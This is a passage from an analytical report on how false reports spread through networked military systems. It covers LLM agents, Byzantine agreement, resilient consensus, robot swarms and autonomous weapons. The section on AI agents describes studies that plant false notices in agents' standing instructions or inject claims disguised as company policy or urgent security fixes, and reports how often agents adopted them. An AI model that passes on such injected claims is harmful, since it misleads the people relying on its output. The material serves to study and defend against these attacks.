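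Of the four civilian cases, the ARPANET collapse most resembles the spread of a false track. Healthy machines accepted corrupted data because it satisfied their rules, passed it on, and sent it back to any machine that had been cleared of it. But the ARPANET stopped working and people began telephoning at once, while a false track leaves every screen looking normal. The IMPs also calculated correct routes, so no messages went to the wrong place. Whether a false report keeps spreading depends on how fast nodes repeat it and how fast others correct it, and models of load include neither rate.

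The CrowdStrike failure is the better comparison for the IFF flaw that the Navy found across its fleet, although a crash is much easier to notice than a missing label. The Iberian blackout is closer to cases in which one unit's loss or absence puts more work on others. That comparison is also loose, because an overworked crew seldom shuts down as a power plant does. It keeps working and makes more mistakes, so the loss of one unit can lead others to produce false data.

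These differences matter most when choosing a remedy. Spare capacity of the right kind would have helped Spain, but faster IMPs would only have spread the three bad updates more quickly. Deleting a false report works only if every node that holds a copy deletes it. The remedy for a shared flaw is to run different software on some nodes, or to release each update to a few nodes before the rest.

A remedy for one kind of failure can also set off another. Suppose five ships share the watch over a stretch of sky equally, and one of them begins to send false tracks. Cutting it off protects the others from its data, but each of them must then carry 1.25 times its normal load. If each can handle only 1.2 times its normal load, all four remaining crews will be overloaded.

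## False statements passed between AI agents

The ARPANET computers passed on the corrupted updates unchanged, so engineers could tell every machine to ignore them. Programs built on large language models rewrite the text they receive. The wording of a false statement can therefore change at each step, which makes the copies harder to find and delete, but each rewriting is also a chance to correct it. In one study published in 2026, false statements spread through whole groups of such programs, while in another from the same year they became rarer from step to step.

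### What an agent does with a statement

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a language model inside software that runs it in a loop. In each pass, the model plans a step, acts through its tools and observes the result. The software can make the agent wait for a person's approval before it acts. Several agents can share a job, with one agent's output becoming part of the next agent's input.

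Such agents sometimes fabricate answers, lose track of long tasks or misstate how confident they are. They do best at writing software, because tests quickly show whether the code works. Reid and colleagues name long-range planning as a weak area because there is no correct answer to check a plan against and early errors compound, and military planning has the same difficulties.

In a hypothetical headquarters, one agent condenses patrol reports, another keeps a list of friendly positions and a third drafts a list of targets. A patrol writes that it expects to leave a village by noon, but the first agent's summary says that it left at noon. The sentence looks ordinary. The second agent stops listing the patrol in the village, and the third can now propose a building there as a target. The whole staff could then be as wrong about where its own troops are as the Marine air controller was in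 Iraq.

### How a false claim grows in a network

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models how one false claim spreads among agents. It counts an agent as having adopted the claim if the agent's output states the claim or depends on it, but not if the agent repeats the claim to reject it.

The agents work in rounds. In each round, an agent that has adopted the claim passes it to each agent that reads its messages with probability *β*. An agent that has adopted it drops it with probability *δ*, through forgetting, self-correction or an outside check. If *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the chance that agent *i* has adopted the claim by round *t*, then

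*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − *β* *s*ⱼ(*t*))],

where the product covers every agent *j* whose messages agent *i* reads. The first term is the chance that the agent already held the claim and keeps it. The second is the chance that it did not hold the claim and picks it up from at least one sender. With *β* = 0.37, an agent that reads three others who all hold the claim will adopt it 75 per cent of the time, since 1 − 0.63³ = 0.75. All three may have got it from one source, so this is double counting in the form of prose.

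While few agents hold the claim, the bracket is close to *β* times the sum of the senders' chances. The claim then grows if

*βρ*(*A*) > *δ*.

*A* is a table with a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere. Its spectral radius, *ρ*(*A*), is the size of its largest eigenvalue. This is the factor by which the number of routes through the network grows with each extra step.

If six agents all read one another, each has five one-step routes, 25 two-step routes and 125 three-step routes, so *ρ*(*A*) is 5. Xie and colleagues estimated *β* at 0.37 and *δ* at 0.025 for a fully connected network of five agents. If the same values hold for six, *βρ*(*A*) is 1.85, which is 74 times *δ*.

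That ratio is the number *R* from the start of this report. An agent keeps the claim for 1/0.025 = 40 rounds on average and passes it to 5 × 0.37 = 1.85 others in each round, so in a large enough network it would pass the claim to 74 agents. This network has only six agents, so it soon runs short of ones that have not adopted the claim. In the model, starting from one agent, the average share of agents holding the claim reaches 80 per cent after two rounds and about 95 per cent after three.

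Better correction after agents accept a claim could not stop it from spreading. *δ* is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so in this network a claim spreads at first whenever *β* is above 0.2, however quickly agents drop it. At the estimated *δ*, *β* would have to fall below 0.005 to prevent this. The practical point to intervene is therefore when an agent accepts a claim.

### Growth and reach

In a one-way chain, each agent reads only the one before it. A chain of five agents has no route longer than four steps, so *ρ*(*A*) is zero. The criterion therefore predicts no growth for any *β*, although an error can still travel to the end of the chain.

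Xie and colleagues tested such a chain, which they call a layered network. The table below lists their estimates for four five-agent networks, along with each network's spectral radius, calculated from its wiring.

| Network | *ρ*(*A*) | *β* | *δ* | Share of agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All read one another | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |
| Star with a central agent | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
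| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with random return links | 0 to 1.7 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |

The one-way chain has the lowest possible spectral radius, yet the error reached 92 per cent of its agents. If an error has a 92 per cent chance of crossing each link, it has a 72 per cent chance of crossing all four, even if each agent gets only one attempt. Xie and colleagues use the threshold to explain cascades in general, but it cannot explain this one. They also leave chains out of their comparison of how far networks lie above the threshold.

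The criterion also had the opposite problem in that comparison. With their defence switched on, four agents that all read one another had a *β* of 0.05 and a *δ* of zero. *βρ*(*A*) was 0.15, so the criterion still predicted growth. But only 8 to 17 per cent of agents ended up with the claim, an average of less than one of the four. A claim that grows by 15 per cent a round takes five rounds to double, and the runs were too short for that growth to matter.

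Growth measures whether an error multiplies as messages circulate among agents, while reach measures how many agents it gets to before the work ends. The path from a sensor through analysis and decision to a weapon runs mostly one way, so its spectral radius can be close to zero. An error can still cause the weapon to fire after a single pass, as the wrong coordinates did near Kandahar without multiplying.

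The estimates are also less solid than the close fit suggests. To measure *β* and *δ*, Xie and colleagues planted a random codeword and counted an agent as affected once its output contained the exact string. Agents can't disagree with a meaningless codeword, so the test measures copying more than belief. They also fitted two parameters to four points on each curve, which makes a close fit fairly easy to get. When they fitted the model to real attacks, the typical gap between prediction and observation was about 17 percentage points, compared with 4 for the codeword in the fully connected network. They describe the threshold as a heuristic, not a calibrated prediction of risk.

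### Six frameworks and a false notice

Xie and colleagues used the codeword runs to calibrate the model. For the main experiments, they used six software frameworks for combining agents, with three or four agents in each. In LangChain and MetaGPT, each agent passes its work to the next. LangGraph and CrewAI have a supervisor that exchanges messages with workers, and in AutoGen and CAMEL all the agents read one shared conversation.

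The researchers first placed a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the standing instructions of the agent that began the work. In five frameworks every agent eventually adopted it, and in LangChain 89 per cent did on average. The frameworks included agents whose job was to review the others' work, so having a reviewer did not reliably stop the error. Language models generally treat their standing instructions as authoritative, so the test shows how an error spreads from a trusted source but reveals little about how easily one could get into those instructions.

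An error that began with the supervisor reached every agent in both star-shaped frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI. When the error began with a worker, the infection rate was only 10 per cent in LangGraph and 16 per cent in CrewAI, because the supervisor had to adopt the claim before other agents could read it.

Xie and colleagues also argue that late corrections are harder. A correction at the second step came after an average of one round of false material, and a correction at the sixth step came after almost four. These averages measure how much false text had built up before the correction, which was bound to increase, and do not show that late corrections failed more often.

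In the second set of experiments, the attacker could send one message but could not change the standing instructions. The tasks were data analysis, mathematics problems and general-knowledge questions, with 60 runs for each combination of framework, task and type of message. When the attacker sent the false claim plainly, it hardly ever reached the final output, although in one combination it did in 47 per cent of runs.

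The attacker then presented the same kind of claim as company policy or as an urgent security fix. In five frameworks, the claim now reached the final output in 77 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the combination. In CrewAI, it did so in 32 to 52 per cent. LangGraph has the same star shape as CrewAI, but its rate was at or close to 100 per cent throughout, so the way the agents are connected cannot account for the difference.

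The jump from plain to disguised messages is the most worrying result for military use, because orders, warnings and intelligence reports routinely carry marks of authority. An attacker who had captured a genuine message could copy its style, and a genuine but outdated order would already have that style.

### Checking claims between agents

Xie and colleagues propose a defence that inspects each message before the next agent reads it. One program splits the message into single claims, and another compares them with claims that the system has already confirmed. Confirmed claims pass, while a claim that contradicts them goes back to the sender with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite it. The user can choose how many of the claims that are neither supported nor contradicted to check against a knowledge base. The rest go forward tagged as uncertain.

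Averaged across three frameworks and all three types of message, the fastest setting kept the false claim out of the final output in 89 per cent of runs, and the strictest did so in 94 per cent. The lowest rate for any single combination was 58 per cent. Asking each agent to review its own output before sending it worked in 32 per cent of runs overall, and in no more than 19 per cent for any framework when the message was disguised.

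Two rival defences kept the false claim out in 79 and 76 per cent of runs, but they often did this by stopping the work. They produced a clean and usable result in only 11 and 16 per cent of runs, compared with 88 per cent for the fastest setting of the new defence. If a headquarters were under attack, a defence that regularly halted its planning would help the attacker.

Detecting false claims made little difference unless the system also blocked or returned them. When Xie and colleagues left detection running but removed that step, the final output was clean in 3 per cent of runs, compared with 2 per cent with no defence at all.

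The defence needs accurate information to check claims against. A headquarters might use its record of friendly positions, but such records can be out of date, as many no-fire zones in Afghanistan were. If the system has confirmed that a village is empty and a new report correctly says that a patrol is still there, the software would send the report back for rewriting because it contradicts a confirmed claim. It would be safer to hold fire whenever claims about friendly positions conflict, until somebody has contacted the unit.

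### Chains that reduced errors

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found that errors shrank as they passed between agents. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent received the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. The experimenters planted no errors. They split every answer into single claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1, with higher scores for weaker support from reference facts and a judging model.

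This hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last in the three-agent chains, and from 0.413 to 0.345 in the two-agent chains. Jamshidi and colleagues also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. They classed 35 per cent as corrected, 19 per cent as weakened, 21 per cent as false claims that remained and 7 per cent as errors that got worse.

Part of the fall in scores comes from the choice of models. The scores by model and by position match so exactly that GPT-5.3 must always have gone first in these chains, and LLaMA-3-70B last whenever there were three agents. A final model that makes fewer unsupported claims would lower the final score even if it ignored the earlier agents' output.

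A further test changed the order of the models. Chains ending with LLaMA scored 0.263 and 0.271, and those ending with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it went first, so it did better, with a lower score, when it had other answers to work from. On these figures, somewhat more than half of the improvement remained when the order changed. The rest probably reflects which model wrote last.

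The improvement also had drawbacks. Factual accuracy in the three-agent chains fell from 0.789 to 0.769, and 11 per cent of the claims disappeared between one answer and the next. Some of the deleted or altered material was true. Removing claims can make an answer safer, and the loss is acceptable in an essay on the Roman Empire. But a summary of a patrol report becomes more dangerous if it omits the patrol's current position, even if it contains no false statement.

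### Why the results differ

Jamshidi and colleagues studied errors that models made on familiar subjects, where a model trained differently has a fair chance of knowing the correct fact. Xie and colleagues planted a notice about a particular project's data source, which general knowledge could not refute. General knowledge is similarly unlikely to expose a false report of a unit's current position.

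The agents' jobs also differed between the chains and the frameworks. In the chains that improved, every agent rewrote the same answer and could reconsider all of it. In several of the frameworks, later agents built on earlier work, so an engineer agent that received a design with a false assumption would write code for that design.

Finally, the measures can give conflicting results for the same run. Suppose a first answer contains ten claims, four of them false, including one that a village is empty. Later agents correct the other three errors but keep that one. The share of false claims falls from 40 to 10 per cent, which is a clear improvement by the method of Jamshidi and colleagues. The method of Xie and colleagues follows one planted claim. If that is the claim about the village, the system has failed completely by their measure, and this is the result that matters for friendly fire.

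The results conflict less than they seem to. When Xie and colleagues sent an undisguised false claim, their agents usually dropped it too. Groups of agents seem fairly good at dropping errors that look doubtful or contradict common knowledge, but bad at dropping errors that are presented as authoritative and concern facts the agents cannot check. A direct test would plant both kinds of error in the same chains. Jamshidi and colleagues included planted errors in their design but did not report results for them.

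### Predicting how far an error gets

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, take an approach that measures reach directly. They ran the same question twice, with and without an error, and measured how much each agent's input and output changed. From many such pairs they estimated how strongly each agent responds to the agents it reads. If *W* is the table of these responses and *L* is the number of steps in the longest route, the combined effect along all routes is

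*S* = *I* + *W* + *W*² + … + *W*ᴸ,

where *I* stands for the error at its starting point. Suppose that one agent feeds two others, which both feed a fourth, and that every link passes on half of a change. Each route delivers 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the fourth agent's output changes by half as much as the first's.

Yu and colleagues treat every call to an agent as a separate node, so even a debate with several rounds becomes a one-way network with no loops. The spectral radius of *W* is therefore always zero. Their calculation uses no threshold, and it can handle a chain without special treatment.

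The researchers tested the method on six ways of organising agents, with three language models from the Qwen family. It ranked the situations by how much an error changed the final answer, and the correlation with the true ranking averaged 0.84, where 1 is perfect. A simpler calculation that went straight from the initial error to the final answer reached 0.47. The method was only slightly better than the simpler calculation at predicting the size of the change, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.25 to 0.26. It could help a designer choose between two arrangements, but it was not accurate enough for a commander to judge how much risk remained.

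The same experiments, in which agents answered questions by combining facts from several documents, compared an error in one agent's input with an error in material that all the agents shared. A factual error given to one agent lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, while one given to all of them lowered it by 16 to 27 points. An error in shared material is a common-cause failure, and here it did several times more harm than an error spreading from one node. Using a larger model did not prevent the loss, as the largest of the three lost 21 to 33 points depending on how the agents were arranged.

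This result helps explain why reviewing agents catch fewer errors than hoped. A reviewer that reads the same false document as the author can follow procedure and still confirm the error, much as the second Patriot battery did near Karbala. The reviewer needs an independent source, such as the patrol's original message or a fresh position report.

Yu and colleagues could also trace some faults to their source. When they disabled one agent, their method identified it 77 per cent of the time, while looking for the largest local change worked 43 per cent of the time. An agent that produced a plausible false statement would be harder to find than the disabled agent, which produced an obvious placeholder saying that no answer was available.

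### From a wrong answer to a weapon

These experiments tested only whether AI agents send and accept false statements, which are the early steps towards friendly fire. None involved a weapon, a military unit or a deadline measured in seconds, so their percentages cannot be used to estimate how often a headquarters would attack its own troops.

False statements passed between agents are a reason to be careful about what an approving officer sees. Suppose the last agent in a chain writes that there are no friendly forces within two kilometres of a target. The officer may be the only human check, but cannot tell from that sentence that it is based on a patrol's plan to leave by noon. If the software also showed the original report and its time, the officer could see that nobody had confirmed the departure. Asking another agent whether the sentence is correct would add little if that agent had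 read the same summary.

Such checks are possible only where there is time to run them. Xie and colleagues' defence needed an average of 150 seconds for a clean result at its fastest setting and 218 seconds at its strictest. A staff planning tomorrow's strikes could easily wait that long, but the Patriot crew that shot down a Tornado in 2003 had about one minute.

False statements would be harder to correct across allied forces, because each country would probably run its own agents. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation can act on a whole system only while it governs every agent in it. A country that discovered a false statement in its own summaries could correct them within minutes, but it would have to ask its allies to find the copies in theirs, which might by then be worded differently.

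## Algorithms that tolerate faulty or lying nodes

Xie and colleagues' defence for AI agents compares each new claim with facts that the system has already confirmed. Often there are no such facts, and a node has only information from other nodes. Since about 1980, computer scientists have worked on the narrower problem of how the honest nodes in a network can agree when some nodes send false values and nobody knows which ones. A Byzantine node is one that may send anything, including different values to different neighbours. The term covers both faulty and compromised nodes because the algorithms treat them alike.

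### Why one Byzantine node defeats three

The name comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), a paper partly funded by the US missile-defence programme. It imagines generals camped around a city who can communicate only by messenger, and some of whom are traitors. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and a solution must meet two conditions:

1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
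2. If the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

Put a radar aircraft in the commander's place and two ships, A and B, in the lieutenants'. The aircraft reports an object as "hostile" or "friendly", and each ship tells the other what it heard. Suppose A hears "hostile" from the aircraft, but B tells A that the aircraft said "friendly". There are two possible explanations:

- The aircraft is honest and sent "hostile" to both ships, and B is Byzantine. The second condition then requires A to accept "hostile".
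- The aircraft is Byzantine and sent "hostile" to A and "friendly" to B. B is honest.

A receives the same messages in both cases, so it has to accept "hostile" in both. By the same reasoning, B has to accept "friendly" whenever the aircraft sends it that message. In the second case, the two honest ships therefore reach opposite conclusions, which breaks the first condition. A better program would not help, because A has no information that distinguishes the two cases.

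In general, withstanding *f* Byzantine nodes with unsigned messages takes at least 3*f* + 1 nodes. If six nodes could withstand two Byzantine ones, then three computers, each simulating two of the six, could withstand one faulty computer, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues also proved that requiring only approximate agreement, such as attack times within ten minutes of each other, does not lower this minimum.

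Four nodes can reach agreement even if one of them is Byzantine, meaning faulty or lying. For example, an aircraft sends a report to three ships, each ship repeats it to the other two, and each takes the majority of the three values it has received. If one ship lies, the other two each have two true values and one false one. If the aircraft lies, all three ships have the same three values and reach the same result. When there is no majority, the ships use a default agreed beforehand. "The Byzantine Generals Problem" uses "retreat" as the default, and for a weapon it would presumably be to hold fire.

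The price is in messages and time. Reports have to pass through *f* + 1 rounds, and with *n* nodes the last round alone takes

(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2) … (*n* − *f* − 1)

messages. That is 6 for four nodes and one Byzantine member, 120 for seven nodes and two, and 3,024 for ten nodes and three. Combining messages reduces the number, but Lamport and colleagues expected it to remain large.

### What signatures change

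The problem is easier if every node signs its messages with a signature that others can check but not forge. B cannot invent a "friendly" report from the aircraft, because it cannot produce the aircraft's signature. If the aircraft signs "hostile" for A and "friendly" for B, the ships exchange the two reports, detect the contradiction, and both use the default. Three nodes are now enough to withstand one Byzantine member, and the method works for any number of Byzantine members as long as the honest nodes can reach one another without relying on a Byzantine relay. Each message also needs a sequence number, or an adversary could resend an old message with a valid signature.

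A signature proves who sent a report but doesn't prove that the report is true. Suppose the aircraft mistakes a friendly jet for a missile, signs "hostile" and sends it to both ships. Both conditions are met, but both ships wrongly classify the jet as hostile. Lamport and colleagues state that their algorithms only ensure that all the working computers use the same input. For an important input, they recommend several separate devices, such as redundant radars as well as redundant computers in a missile defence system.

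Byzantine agreement would therefore not have helped with the wrong coordinates near Kandahar. It also would not stop the attack that Yao and colleagues simulated, in which a drone with a false position sent the same value to every neighbour.

### Averaging without the extremes

Nodes that measure the same position or speed rarely get identical numbers, so they need a way to agree on one. In a simple method, each node repeatedly averages its value with its neighbours', but a single Byzantine node can then shift all the others' values by any amount.

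LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, designed a protocol that needs only local information. Its rule is known as W-MSR, for weighted mean-subsequence-reduced. The designer chooses a number *F*, the most Byzantine neighbours that any node should have to withstand. In each round, a node does the following:

1. It collects its neighbours' values.
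2. Of the values above its own, it drops the *F* highest, or all of them if there are fewer than *F*.
3. Of the values below its own, it drops the *F* lowest in the same way.
4. It averages the remaining values with its own.

Suppose *F* is 1 and a node with the value 100 receives 99, 101, 102 and 400. A plain average of all five values is 160.4. The rule drops 99 and 400, and the average of the remaining values, 100, 101 and 102, is 101.

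The rule keeps a false value only if it lies between two honest ones. If a Byzantine neighbour's value is above the node's own and the rule keeps it, the rule must have dropped a value at least as high from an honest neighbour. Even a false value that the rule drops can have a small effect. Without the neighbour that sent 400, the rule would have dropped 102 instead, and the result would have been 100.5. The rule also dropped 99, which was probably a good measurement.

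*Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2022) gives the usual definition of success. The honest nodes' values must stay within a range set by their own starting values and converge on a single number, but that number does not have to be correct.

### The links the rule needs

*Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) describes how nodes with many links can fail to agree even when none of them is Byzantine. Suppose one group of ten ships holds the value 100 and another group of ten holds 200. Each ship has ten links, nine to the rest of its group and one to a ship in the other group. With *F* set to 1, every ship discards the one neighbour's value that differs from the rest and keeps its own, so the groups never agree.

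A network is *r*-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of its nodes, at least one group contains a node with *r* or more neighbours outside that group. The two groups need not include every node in the network. W-MSR is guaranteed to work if no node has more than *F* Byzantine neighbours and the network is (2*F* + 1)-robust. Lower robustness is not enough in general, because W-MSR fails on some 2*F*-robust networks, according to *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022).

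For *F* = 1, the network must be 3-robust. Five ships all linked to one another barely meet this condition. The twenty ships in two groups do not meet it, because no ship has more than one neighbour outside its own group.

These proofs are easy to get slightly wrong. *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022) used a computer to check the W-MSR proof line by line, and found that the main theorem was imprecisely worded and several steps were missing. The checked version still proves that the nodes converge. Forty years earlier, Lamport and colleagues warned that they knew of no area where informal reasoning was more likely to lead to errors.

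### Tests with physical robots

Researchers at the Université Libre de Bruxelles and their partners have tested a different approach on real robots. Every robot keeps a copy of a blockchain, a shared log in which each new block contains a code calculated from the one before, so nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed. All the robots also run the same program on the log, which determines which reports count.

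In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023), up to 24 small wheeled robots estimated how much of a tiled floor was white. The correct answer was 25 per cent, but up to nine of the robots always reported zero. Each robot paid 40 tokens to submit an estimate. If the estimate was close enough to the swarm's current average, the robot got its tokens back plus a share of the tokens lost by robots whose estimates were rejected. Every robot also received a basic income of tokens at increasingly long intervals, so a robot whose estimates kept being rejected could soon afford to submit very few.

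In the physical runs, five for each setting, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points even with nine Byzantine robots out of 24. When a quarter of the robots were Byzantine, a plain average was off by more than 6.5 points, while the token system's error stayed below 2.1. The swarm took longer to settle as the number of Byzantine robots rose. Blocks had to be at least 15 seconds apart, and the average load on a robot's processor rose from about 5 to 31 per cent. Radio traffic was light, at about 2 kilobytes a second per robot in a simulated swarm of 120.

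*Swarm Oracle* (Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test. Twelve robots had to agree on the colour of a marked landmark while up to four attackers sent false reports, stayed silent, did both, or physically got in the way. The robots reached a decision only after more than two-thirds of the tokens set aside for it had been used to back reports, whether for or against. A higher threshold would have let attackers holding less than a third of the tokens block every decision by staying silent, and a lower one would have let them supply most of the reports that counted.

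In 200 physical trials, 160 of them with attackers, the robots never agreed on a wrong answer. One or two attackers lengthened the time to a decision by less than half, but three or four lengthened it sharply. Some attackers formed a wall in front of the landmark, which no rule about messages can prevent. In 400 longer simulated runs with four attackers, the attackers gained control five times. Four attackers among twelve robots is exactly a third, so a single accidental fault in an honest robot could be enough to give them control. In the simulations, the first agreement took six minutes on average, but the time fell to 3.7 minutes after about five agreements as the attackers lost tokens.

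Both tests had a fixed membership. In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), robots could join during the run and vote one another out. (A DAO is an organisation whose rules are written into a blockchain.) Each voter submitted a list of suspects, and any robot on at least half of the lists had to leave.

In one set of simulations, a swarm of 12 honest robots faced a stream of Byzantine newcomers, including two more after every removal. When newcomers had to submit ten valid estimates before they could vote, the Byzantine share reached as much as 80 per cent but fell below a third in the last 15 minutes, when no more arrived. When a single estimate was enough, the newcomers voted out the honest robots. This could also stop the robots from adding blocks to the log, and then no robot could be voted out. Zakir and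 colleagues repeated the test with eight physical robots, once in each of four settings, and the numbers fell in roughly the same way as in simulation. These four runs show that the software works on real hardware, but they are too few to establish how reliable it is.

Zakir and colleagues also beat the 2023 filter in an open swarm. Their "smart" Byzantine robots reported values 9 points below the current average, just inside the 10-point limit their paper gives for the filter (the 2023 paper gives 20). The filter accepted the reports, and the estimate drifted towards zero.

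None of the tests involved a weapon. They took minutes, but ships could need a very different amount of time, because the robots had to drive around to make measurements and could exchange data only when about 10 to 15 centimetres apart. Networked computers could vote much faster, though their evidence about who is friendly would probably be much worse.

### When the one correct node is outvoted

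Suppose five nodes estimate the chance that an approaching jet is hostile. Four have received no IFF reply and put it at 0.9, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. The fifth has received a valid encrypted reply and puts it at 0.05. With W-MSR and *F* = 1, each of the four drops the 0.05 as an extreme value. The fifth node drops one of the 0.9s and averages the rest with its own estimate, which gives 0.65. After one round, the only node that was right also rates the jet as more likely hostile than friendly.

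Byzantine agreement does somewhat better because it delivers the fifth node's "friendly" report intact to every other node, but the majority vote that follows discards it. On the night USS Gettysburg fired on its own carrier's jets, friendly tracks were visible elsewhere in the strike group, but a vote among displays that mostly showed "unknown" would not have protected the jets.

Honest nodes are often outvoted because they observe from a different place than the others. In the arena that Zakir and colleagues used, the white tiles were clustered in two corners, so a robot that had spent its time there could honestly report a high figure and appear to be lying. The same can happen to a radar aircraft when it is the only node that can see beyond the ships' horizon. The robots in the arena also flagged any three or more members with nearly identical estimates as possible colluders, so honest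 robots came under suspicion as their estimates converged.

One remedy is to count only votes based on evidence. A ship that received no IFF reply would then abstain instead of voting "hostile". In the example, that leaves one vote for "friendly" and none against. The nodes would have to send their observations along with their conclusions, because a receiving node cannot tell from a value of 0.9 alone whether it is based on a radar signature or on a missing reply.

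### When every node has the same flaw

The guarantees all assume a limit on how many nodes are wrong. A network of 13 nodes can withstand four Byzantine ones. If each node has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that five or more fail together is about one in eight million. But if all 13 run the same software, and that software has a one-in-a-thousand chance of misreading a particular kind of jet, the chance that all 13 are wrong is at least one in a thousand. Adding another hundred identical nodes would not reduce it.

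The voting would look normal because the messages would have valid signatures, no node would contradict itself, and there would be no extreme values for W-MSR to discard. The same would be true of a swarm whose members all receive the same false satellite signal.

Lamport and colleagues recommended redundant radars, which protect against the failure of one radar. They offer less protection when they are the same type, as those of the Patriot batteries near Karbala were. Evidence from independent kinds of sources, such as an infrared camera or the carrier's list of aircraft still to land, is better.

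For voting to protect against a shared flaw, each kind of evidence must get one vote, rather than each node. If five ships with the same combat system get five votes and the carrier's list gets one, a flaw in that system can still outvote the list five to one. When votes are counted by kind of evidence, an attacker who has corrupted the combat system controls only one vote, however many ships run it. Outvoting the attacker takes at least two other kinds of evidence that can identify the same object in time, and these may not be available at night at 20 kilometres.

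### When jamming cuts the links

Five ships that are all linked to one another have ten links. If jamming cuts any one of them, the network is still 3-robust, and W-MSR with *F* = 1 keeps its guarantee. If it cuts any two, the network is no longer 3-robust. For example, if both lost links belonged to the same ship, that ship has only two neighbours, and each of the other four has at most one neighbour outside their group of four. Neither the single ship nor the group of four then includes a ship with the three outside neighbours that 3-robustness requires. The ships may still agree, but agreement is no longer guaranteed.

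Byzantine agreement with unsigned messages has a similar problem. A ship cannot distinguish a dead link from a dead node, so a system built to withstand one failure cannot tolerate another once a jammer has cut one link. Signed messages make agreement much more tolerant of lost links, which do no harm as long as the honest nodes remain connected. But a ship still has to decide how long to wait for a message, which requires a known limit on delays and reasonably well synchronised clocks.

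Splitting the network is worse. Pacheco and colleagues warn that methods such as W-MSR may fail when a sparse swarm breaks into separate parts, especially if the attackers concentrate on one neighbourhood. Three Byzantine nodes are a minority in a swarm of twelve, but they become a majority if jamming isolates them with two honest nodes. Requiring two-thirds of the whole swarm to agree avoids this danger, but the swarm then can't make decisions while too many members are out of reach.

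In one test by Strobel and colleagues, eight robots were spread so thinly that most had no contact at any given moment, but they still converged once they had met often enough. This worked because the robots had time to wait, whereas a ship with a missile approaching cannot wait for the network to reconnect.

Nodes can keep a network connected by relaying one another's values over several steps, and Strobel and colleagues suggest using drones as messengers for robots on the ground. *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) describes another approach, judging a sender partly by the physical signal it transmits and not only by the data. For example, a ship might check whether a report supposedly from a drone to the north really arrives from the north. This can expose an impostor when there are too few neighbours for a vote, but it won't reveal that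 a genuine drone has a bad sensor.

Reducing *F* to suit the links that remain after jamming would be a mistake. At *F* = 0 the rule needs very few links, but it becomes an ordinary average, so the jammer has removed the protection against false values without compromising any node.

### Letting one friendly report block fire

All these methods treat mistaking a friend for an enemy and mistaking an enemy for a friend alike, but a crew may prefer to treat them differently. One option is a veto, in which any credible report that an object is friendly stops an attack on it, however many nodes disagree.

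Suppose each of five nodes has an independent 70 per cent chance of recognising a friendly jet. A majority recognises it 84 per cent of the time, and at least one node does so 99.8 per cent of the time. Letting any single node veto an attack therefore reduces the share of friendly jets at risk from about one in six to one in 400. But if each node also mistakes an enemy missile for a friendly aircraft 2 per cent of the time, the veto lets nearly one missile in ten through unopposed, while a majority vote almost never lets one through.

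An enemy would make that figure much worse, because it takes three compromised nodes to defeat a majority of five but only one to defeat the veto. An enemy who had captured a single drone with valid credentials could label every incoming missile as friendly, and the signatures would all pass verification. He might not need a captured node if he could replay a friendly aircraft's reply, or if he flew his own aircraft so close behind a returning jet that the ships merged the two into one track.

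The scheme therefore depends mostly on how "credible" is defined. A ship could accept a veto only from a node that had received the encrypted reply itself, and only for one track. The veto could also expire unless the node renewed it. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 3 kilometres in ten seconds, so a false veto of that length would use up about an eighth of a ship's warning time against a missile first seen at 25 kilometres. The ship could tolerate that delay, but it would be fatal if the missile were already 2 kilometres away. An enemy with several captured nodes could also issue false vetoes one after another until the missile arrived.

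## Limits on firing, tests and rules meant to contain a failure

Votes and vetoes determine which reports a network accepts, but some false reports will get past them. Weapons designers and governments therefore also try to limit the damage a weapon can do after accepting one.

### Many weapons with the same flaw

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, set out the reasons for such limits before many of the weapons existed. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, compares weapons that wait for a person to approve each target with weapons that choose targets by themselves. His argument has five premises:

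1. Complex weapons sometimes fail, however carefully people test them. Rigorous testing can cut software errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code, but the F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines. Even the lower rate would leave 2,000 errors.
2. The damage from a failure depends on how much force the weapon can use before somebody corrects it. That depends on its warheads, ammunition, reach and rate of fire, and on how long the correction takes.
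3. A weapon that needs approval for each target stops after every attack, so its operator can refuse the next one. An autonomous weapon can keep attacking until it runs out of ammunition.
4. Identical weapons have identical flaws, so a military has to add up the possible damage from every weapon of that type in use.
5. People differ, and thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once.

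Autonomous weapons could fail less often than people and still be more dangerous, because one flaw could make many of them attack their own side.

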